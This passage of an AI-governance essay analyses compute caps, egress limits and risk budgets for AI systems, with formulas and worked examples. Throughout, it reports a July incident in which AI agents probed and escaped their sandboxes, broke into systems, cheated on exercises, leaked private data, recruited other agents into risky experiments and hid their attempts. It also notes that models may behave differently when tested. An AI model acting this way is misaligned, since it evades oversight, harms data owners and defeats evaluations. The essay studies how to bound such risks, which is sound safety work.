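Later work mostly agrees about the proxy. Heim and Koessler reached the same view later in 2024, and that November *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* described the size of a training run as "sometimes a proxy for risk". It says that agreements may later have to cover inference or post-training. It suggests that an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, but uses compute thresholds instead because AI safety is too poorly understood to work out the details. Aaron Scher,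 who co-wrote the paper, later helped write the 2025 draft treaty that bans training above a FLOP threshold. So the main disagreement is about how to act when no better measure is available in time.

The July attack gives some idea of how much harm can vary between models of similar scale. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal OpenAI research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes the two models as comparable in scale, but it had trained the research model to be unusually persistent. These shares don't show how much more likely one model was to misbehave than the other, because they also depend on how many agents OpenAI launched on each.

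In a follow-up test by OpenAI, giving agents the instructions and surrounding software of its public products could reduce their tendency to break into computer systems during the exercises by a factor of more than 100. The result is preliminary and covers one kind of misbehaviour, but it shows why a FLOP limit on running models gives such a loose bound on harm. Suppose the harm per FLOP can be anything from k to 100k. A limit of L FLOP then guarantees only that harm stays below 100kL. To keep harm below kL, the regulator would have to cut the limit by a factor of 100, for example from 10^25 FLOP to 10^23, which would also stop a great deal of harmless use.

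The choice of task mattered too. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and some of these were probably impossible. The unsolved exercises made up 22 percent of the set but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Removing the impossible exercises might have prevented more trouble than a large cut in compute.

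The best argument for counting compute is still that a developer can do it before the model exists. Nobody can test the model's capabilities until then, and by that point someone could steal or misuse it. This may justify a filter or even a ban, but a regulator cannot use it to work out how much harm a given limit allows.

A regulator could also combine compute limits with capability tests by releasing an allowance in stages. A developer planning a run of 10^26 FLOP might receive its allowance in ten instalments of 10^25 FLOP and have to test the partly trained model before each new one. The developer would learn about a dangerous capability at most one instalment after it emerged, as long as the tests could detect it.

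### A cap that loosens by itself

A fixed compute cap becomes more permissive over time because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the compute required falls by a factor of about 6 a year, with an uncertainty range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has estimated a factor higher than 6.

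If the compute required falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a fixed cap C allows what once took

C × g^t

If g is 6, then after two years a cap of 10^25 FLOP allows models that would originally have taken 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train. At that rate, a fixed cap becomes ten times looser about every 15 months. A regulator who chose 10^25 because models trained with that much compute seemed safe would soon allow models that nobody had examined when the cap was set.

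The obvious remedy is to lower the cap on a schedule. If the cap also falls sixfold a year, it drops from 10^25 to 1.7 × 10^24 after one year and 2.8 × 10^23 after two. The level of capability it allows stays constant only if the schedule matches the true rate at which the compute needed for that capability falls. The next table shows the capability each kind of cap would allow after two years, measured by the compute that capability would have taken at the start.

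| True yearly gain in efficiency | Fixed cap of 10^25 (FLOP) | Cap that falls sixfold a year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 times | 9 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^26 | 10^25 |
| 50 times | 2.5 × 10^28 | 6.9 × 10^26 |

Within Epoch's range, the falling cap could be 36 times too strict or 69 times too loose after two years. A regulator could reduce the error by measuring progress as it happens, for example by checking each year how much compute developers need to reach a fixed score on a set of tests. But measurement takes time. If the regulator's information is six months old and g is 6, developers are √6, or about 2.4, times as efficient as the regulator assumes. The regulator would need a safety margin of 59 percent to cover that gap, far more than the 10 percent in the earlier examples.

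A falling cap also becomes harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty leaves groups of 16 H100 chips unmonitored. After two years, a group of that size could reach the cap in less than seven months, and after three years it could do so in 34 days. The regulator would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, including those of many more owners who have no interest in building a powerful model.

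Governments might instead try to slow the gains. Experiments on training methods need compute, so a tight cap could delay some discoveries, although DeepSeek's example suggests it would encourage others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* names progress in algorithms as one of the core difficulties in checking compliance with such agreements.

An egress cap can also become outdated. The limit is proportional to the size of the weights, so if a developer fits the same capability into half as many bytes, a 68 GB cap has to fall to 34 GB to give the same protection. This is easier to correct because the developer knows the size of each model it serves. Better methods of compressing stolen weights also require a lower cap, but the developer may not hear about them.

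### When later restraint can't repair the damage

A laboratory that stays within its egress cap on 364 days of the year and has its model weights stolen on the remaining day has a compliance rate of 99.7 percent. That rate would be good for a service that sometimes answers customers slowly, but it is not a useful measure of the harm from a theft, because the thief keeps the copy.

After the July attack, Hugging Face could replace credentials, and OpenAI could rebuild the systems that agents had taken over. But agents also copied portions of private datasets into public repositories, where anyone could have downloaded them. That damage may not have been repairable, because removing the data from the repositories would not delete any downloaded copies.

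A budget can still help with an irreversible event that takes a long time to complete, such as stealing a large model through a narrow link or finishing a large training run. On a cluster limited to 10^19 FLOP/s, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes at least 11.6 days, so an inspector who reads the meter daily has several chances to stop it. At 10^20 FLOP/s, the same run could finish in 28 hours, and the inspector might get only one chance. For both theft and training, the benefit comes from the limit on speed and depends on someone responding in time.

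A developer can also contain a finished model for as long as it controls every copy. After the July attack, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it, and locked away the stored versions. It also decided not to resume training the model from the September incident. So if exceeding a compute limit produces a dangerous model, the developer can still delete it or lock it up, provided that nobody has taken the weights. An egress cap therefore protects the developer's ability to undo a mistake under the compute budget. The developer loses that ability if it publishes the weights or someone steals them.

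### A scarce allowance and its worst use

Cutting an allowance by 90 percent may reduce harm by less than 90 percent, because people and agents who run short usually give up what matters least to them. A thief would usually give up ordinary traffic before giving up theft. Harm would fall by the full 90 percent if users cut every kind of use equally.

Suppose 100 GB leaves a site each day, and 1 GB of it does 90 percent of the harm. If the operator cut traffic to 10 GB by dropping data at random, harm would fall by 90 percent on average. A thief who could choose what to send would keep the harmful 1 GB and drop other data, so harm would fall by only about 9 percent. In the inequality for a bound, f(L) must therefore be the most harm anyone could do with L units, rather than the average harm from past use, which could be far lower.

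Each of the July agents had a limited budget for its own exercise, and some used what remained of it on risky experiments. One agent that coordinated much of the cheating often appointed others as recruiters. According to METR, the recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that could ruin their own chances but would teach the group something. An agent close to its limit presumably had less to lose. METR relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts and warns that they make mistakes, so it is uncertain how often this happened.

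Sharing information also made the agents more dangerous as a group. METR thinks even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones alone. This weakens any scheme that gives each agent a separate allowance, even if the allowances add up correctly. An amount of compute that leaves one agent nearly harmless alone may not be safe to give to each of 1,200 agents working together. Whoever sets the budget has to know how harm rises with the total when agents cooperate, and nobody had measured that before July.

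In one case, harm did rise with the measured amount, which favours a compute allowance for each agent. OpenAI had given its agents different amounts of reasoning, the text a model writes to itself while working, and some had far more than its customers can buy. OpenAI found that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the message board. A lower limit might have kept some agents from finding the board, but it would also have defeated the purpose of the tests, which was to find out the most the models could do.

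## Budgets counted in attempts, probability or expected harm

An operator might limit the number of attempts an agent gets, instead of its bytes or FLOP, because OpenAI's agents were more likely to probe their sandboxes the longer they could work. It could also limit the probability of harm, or the expected harm, which is the sum of each bad outcome's size multiplied by its probability. All three are closer than bytes or FLOP to what a regulator cares about, but somebody has to estimate the probabilities, which can't be counted the way bytes can.

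### A cap on attempts

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) treats an agent's run as a series of attempts, such as calls to a software tool. At each attempt the agent may finish its task, stop safely (by giving up or asking a person), or do something outside its permissions that takes effect, which Bouke calls an escape. A monitor may also shut it down. If none of these happens, the run continues. Statisticians call such endings competing hazards, because whichever comes first rules out the others.

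Let e be the chance of an escape at each attempt, and h the chance that the run ends at that attempt in any way, including an escape. A run reaches attempt t only if none of the earlier attempts ended it, which has probability (1 − h)^(t−1). The chance of an escape at exactly attempt t is therefore e(1 − h)^(t−1), and adding this up over K attempts gives

F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

The operator wants F(K) to stay at or below a tolerance τ. Rearranging gives (1 − h)^K ≥ 1 − τh/e, and taking logarithms gives the largest allowed number of attempts:

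K = ln(1 − τh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down

Suppose e is 0.0001, h is 0.05 and the tolerance τ is 0.001. Then τh/e is 0.5, and ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 is 13.5, so the cap is 13 attempts. The chance of an escape is 0.00097 with 13 attempts and 0.00102 with 14.

As K grows, F(K) approaches e/h, which is 0.002 here. If the tolerance is at least that high, no cap is needed, because the agent's runs nearly always end some other way first. An operator can lower e/h by getting the agent to stop more readily. If extra safe stops raise h to 0.1 and e stays the same, e/h falls to 0.001 and the cap becomes unnecessary.

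The result is very sensitive to e, as the next table shows for the same h and tolerance.

| Chance of escape at each attempt | Largest number of attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.00005 | No cap needed |
| 0.0001 | 13 |
| 0.0002 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 1 |

To show with 95 percent confidence that e is below 0.0001, the operator would need about 30,000 attempts without a single escape.

The formula also helps explain why impossible exercises caused so much trouble in July. An agent can't finish a task that has no solution, so if it never gives up and nobody stops it, its run can end only in an escape, and F(K) approaches 1. In ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, letting GPT-5 flag a task for a human cut its cheating from 54 to 9 percent. Bouke cautions that the option may have changed how often the model tried to cheat, as well as how often it stopped.

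The command to stop also has to work, because an agent's willingness to stop adds nothing to h if the command fails. In one incident that Bouke reviews, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but the command failed because of a configuration error. It tried to give up seven more times.

### When the cap stops working

The formula assumes that e and h don't depend on the cap, but some of the July agents took bigger risks when they had little budget left. If e rises tenfold, to 0.001, in the last three attempts before the cap, the chance of an escape with a cap of 13 attempts is 0.0025, two and a half times the tolerance. Lowering the cap to 5 raises the chance slightly, to 0.0028, because more runs last long enough to reach the riskier final attempts.

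Bouke writes that raising the cap never lowers the chance of an escape, whatever the hazards. The claim holds only if the hazards stay the same when the cap changes, as this example shows. He does warn that a bound worked out for one budget doesn't carry over to another without a model of how behaviour changes. An operator could hide the budget from the agent, but the agent might still guess it. In 90 of the 102 safety evaluations Bouke audited, it's unclear whether the agent knew its budget.

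Each agent needs a much smaller tolerance when many are running. If 1,200 independent agents each get 13 attempts, the chance that at least one escapes is 69 percent. To keep that chance within 0.001, each agent could be allowed a risk of only about 8 × 10^−7, which is less than the risk of a single attempt, so no agent could make any attempts. Dividing the tolerance this way is safe even if the agents tend to fail together, because the chance of at least one escape never exceeds the sum of the agents' separate chances. The method fails if agents raise each other's e by sharing what they learn.

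The evaluations in the audit measured budgets in 17 different units, including tool calls and minutes of elapsed time, so the same number can mean different allowances. When a second reader checked a sample of 30, the two readers agreed on the unit in only half the cases. None of the 102 evaluations published everything needed to estimate the hazards, and the results of 79 didn't distinguish agents that ran out of budget from agents that failed.

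### Dividing a budget of risk

A budget can also be set in units of risk. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define the risk of an AI system as the expected harm from its behaviour over a set time, and divide it among the system's data (D), hardware (H) and models (M):

R ≈ R_D + R_H + R_M

Each part has its own budget, and the three add up to the overall budget. Suppose the budgets are 3, 2 and 5 units, and the estimated risks are 4, 1 and 3. The total risk is 8, within the overall budget of 10, but the risk from the data is one unit over its budget. CENTRY would then restrict the data that the system may use. Separate budgets are stricter than a single total, and the operator can see from them what to change.

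The split is partly a bookkeeping choice, though. Banerjee and Raju don't claim that the three parts are independent, or that a system's behaviour always shows which part caused a problem. If a system becomes dangerous only when it has both bad data and plenty of computing power, the operator could assign the risk to either, and that choice determines which budget is exceeded.

CENTRY infers risks from the AI system's inputs and actions, which it uses to predict what should happen next. When a prediction is wrong, it estimates how far each part of the system is responsible and updates that part's risk rating. If a rating passes its threshold, CENTRY can change the data, hardware or models in use. A compute allowance could therefore change with the hardware's risk rating instead of staying at a fixed number of FLOP.

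One of the paper's theorems shows how accurate the ratings have to be. The chance that the true risk is over budget is at most η + α, where η is the chance that it is over budget while the rating is within its threshold, and α is the chance that the rating exceeds its threshold. To keep three parts within budget for ten periods with 99 percent confidence, the 30 separate chances of going over budget can add up to no more than 1 percent, or about 0.033 percent each. If η is 0.1 percent, the theorem can't give that assurance, however well the operator responds to the ratings.

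Measuring η requires cases in which the true risk is known. Banerjee and Raju suggest building a database of such cases from controlled experiments, audits and investigations of past incidents.

CENTRY's evidence is mostly mathematical. The paper presents more than two dozen theorems and an illustrative example, and it openly acknowledges that many of its assumptions are strong. None of the seven contributions it lists is a test on a working AI system. The paper therefore states the conditions under which a risk budget would hold, but does not show that any operator can meet them.

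### Severe harms without a price

Adding up risks requires a common unit, and Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) argue in *RADE* that some harms don't have one. They score a language-model service by the value it delivers minus its costs, including the expected damage from harms with a defensible price, such as a refund issued by mistake. For harms without such a price, such as a severe clinical error or a leak of sensitive personal data, they set a maximum probability per request. A service has to stay within all of these probability budgets before its value counts.

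Suppose design X earns $3 a request and leaks a private record once in a million requests, while design Y earns $1.50 and leaks once in 10 million. If each leak is priced at $1 million, X is worth an average of $2 a request and Y $1.40, so X is worth more even though it leaks ten times as often. A budget of at most one leak in 5 million requests rules out X however much it earns.

However, a per-request budget doesn't limit total leaks, just as a per-run threshold in FLOP doesn't limit total compute. At the 2.5 billion requests a day that Bornstein and Bedi assume for OpenAI, a budget of one leak per 5 million requests would allow 500 leaks a day. Allowing only one expected leak a year would require a budget of about one per 900 billion requests. Showing that the service met that budget would take about three years of traffic without a leak.

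The overall failure rate can also be within budget when one group's rate is not. Suppose the budget is one failure in 10,000 requests, and a group of users who make 5 percent of the requests has one failure in 1,000. If everyone else has one in 20,000, the overall rate is just within budget, although this group's rate is ten times the limit. Abbas and colleagues say the budget should hold for each affected group separately, which is fairer but takes more data. To show that this group is within budget, the operator would need about 30,000 of its requests without a failure, or about 600,000 requests across all users.

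Abbas and colleagues don't want operators to set budgets alone, because operators benefit from loose ones. They would involve regulators, independent overseers or the people at risk, and publish the reasons for each figure. They describe their paper as conceptual, and it contains no experiment. Its example budgets are in words, such as "extremely low" for severe errors by a clinical assistant.

### Thresholds based on expected harm

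Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, do put numbers on harm, in order to give AI companies a common minimum threshold. They choose scenarios, estimate the yearly harm in each one without AI, and then estimate how much a model would add. In each scenario,

expected harm = attempts a year × chance of success × harm per success

Indicators such as test scores stand in for quantities nobody can observe directly, such as how often criminals would succeed with a model's help.

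For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion in worldwide damage a year and divide it among ten kinds of attack. One is ransomware against large companies, with 50,000 attempts a year, half of them successful, at $4 million each, or $100 billion in all. They assume that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add 10 percent more attempts. They put the success rate of these at 60 percent, because the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 trials. The added harm is

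5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

The ten kinds total $67.9 billion for a model that anyone can use through a public API. The next table gives the estimates for other kinds of access.

| Who can use the model | Added harm a year ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with the weights published | 135.8 |
| Anyone, through a public API | 67.9 |
| Anyone, through an API with safety filters | 39.3 |
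| Vetted customers | 0.32 |
| The company's own staff | Under 0.01 |

They compare these figures with $1 billion, which California and New York use in defining catastrophic risk. Getting below that amount would require safeguards that cut exposure to 1/67.9, or about 1.5 percent, of what public access allows. The comparison is loose, because California's figure applies to a single incident and the estimates are yearly totals.

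Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their inputs are uncertain. The $500 billion could be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to that total, and they assumed the effects of different kinds of access. They also leave out the help that AI gives defenders. If that help cancelled three quarters of the added harm from simpler crimes such as phishing, the public API figure would fall to $30.7 billion.

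The success rate is a bigger problem. The calculation uses 60 percent, but multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of an attack gives 8.4 percent, and Anterola and colleagues don't resolve the conflict. With the lower figure, the added harm from attacks on large companies would be $2.5 billion instead of $18 billion. The calculation also counts only the extra attempts. If the model also raised existing criminals' success rate from 50 to 60 percent, the added harm from ransomware against large companies would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

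The test score has little effect on the total. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion, because most of the estimate comes from simpler crimes. By this calculation, even that model would need its exposure cut to 2 percent.

### The limits they propose

A model crosses the proposed cyber threshold by completing the simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with 100 million tokens per trial and a number of trials fixed in advance. The threshold isn't derived from the harm estimate, and Anterola and colleagues say it would stand even if the dollar figures changed. Two models had crossed it by April 2026: Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed the attack in 2 of 10 trials.

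A model crosses the threshold only if the lower end of a confidence interval is above zero. This rule is meant to stop one lucky run from deciding the result, but with the interval chosen, a single completion always puts the lower end above zero. A model can also stay under the threshold by luck. One that completes the attack 10 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance of failing all ten trials.

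Anterola and colleagues propose no working limit for biological weapons. They suggest that a limit might apply when a model doubles an attacker's chance of success, but the evidence needed to calculate the increase doesn't exist. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that experts have almost nothing to check their estimates against.

For automated AI research, they limit the speed of progress instead of expected harm. A company crosses the threshold if AI makes its models improve at least five times as fast as the past trend for at least three months. They measure improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores. Anthropic's best score, on its own version of the index, rose 16 points in the 134 days before Mythos Preview. That is 43.6 points a year against a past trend of 16.4, or 2.7 times as fast, which is below the threshold. This limit is the easiest of the three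 to check from published scores, but it doesn't measure how much harm faster progress would do.

### How to show that an estimate is over budget

If an egress counter reads 52 GB against an allowance of 50 GB, the project has exceeded its budget, even if people disagree about whether the allowance is right. FLOP are harder to meter, but a run still uses a definite number of them. A breach of a probability budget is harder to detect, because a run with a 1-in-500 chance of an escape usually looks exactly like a run with a 1-in-1,000 chance.

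One way to tell them apart is to count escapes over many runs, as bank supervisors count bad trading days. An operator who exactly met a tolerance of 0.001 would average 3 escapes in 3,000 runs, but would see seven or more about 3 percent of the time. A regulator who accepted that 3 percent chance of a false alarm would have to wait for seven escapes before concluding that the operator had exceeded the tolerance. Banks can survive a few bad days, but a budget for catastrophes shouldn't be tested by waiting for several to happen.

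Blocked attempts give an earlier warning, before anyone is harmed. Bouke splits e into a × b, where a is the chance that the agent tries something outside its permissions and b is the chance that the attempt takes effect. In one study he cites, an agent tried a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. If a and b are both 0.01, e is 0.0001, and about 99 of every 10,000 logged attempts should be blocked. If 200 are blocked instead, a has roughly doubled, and so has e if b is unchanged, which cuts the cap from 13 attempts to 5.

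This works only if the log is complete and b stays the same. An agent may learn from being blocked and find a better route, or it may hide what it tried, as METR found some of the July agents doing. Only 23 of the 102 evaluations in Bouke's audit even partly distinguish blocked attempts from successful ones.

A regulator could also write the calculation into the rule, so that the calculated result determines whether the limit has been exceeded. The NRC does this for radiation with its Reference Man, but the cyber estimate has no comparable physical basis. If the limit for attacks on large companies were $10 billion, the same model would exceed it if the calculation used a 60 percent success rate and fall well below it at 8.4 percent. The rule would have to specify which rate to use, and a company could reasonably object to either.

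The regulator could instead put the burden of proof on the operator by setting the allowance from the highest value of e consistent with the evidence. After 10,000 attempts without an escape, the operator can claim with 95 percent confidence only that e is below 0.0003, which allows 3 attempts per run. After 30,000 attempts without an escape, the allowance rises to 13. Anyone could then check whether the operator had exceeded its allowance by counting attempts. The test attempts would have to resemble real use, though, and Anterola and colleagues warn that a model may perform differently when it recognises a test.
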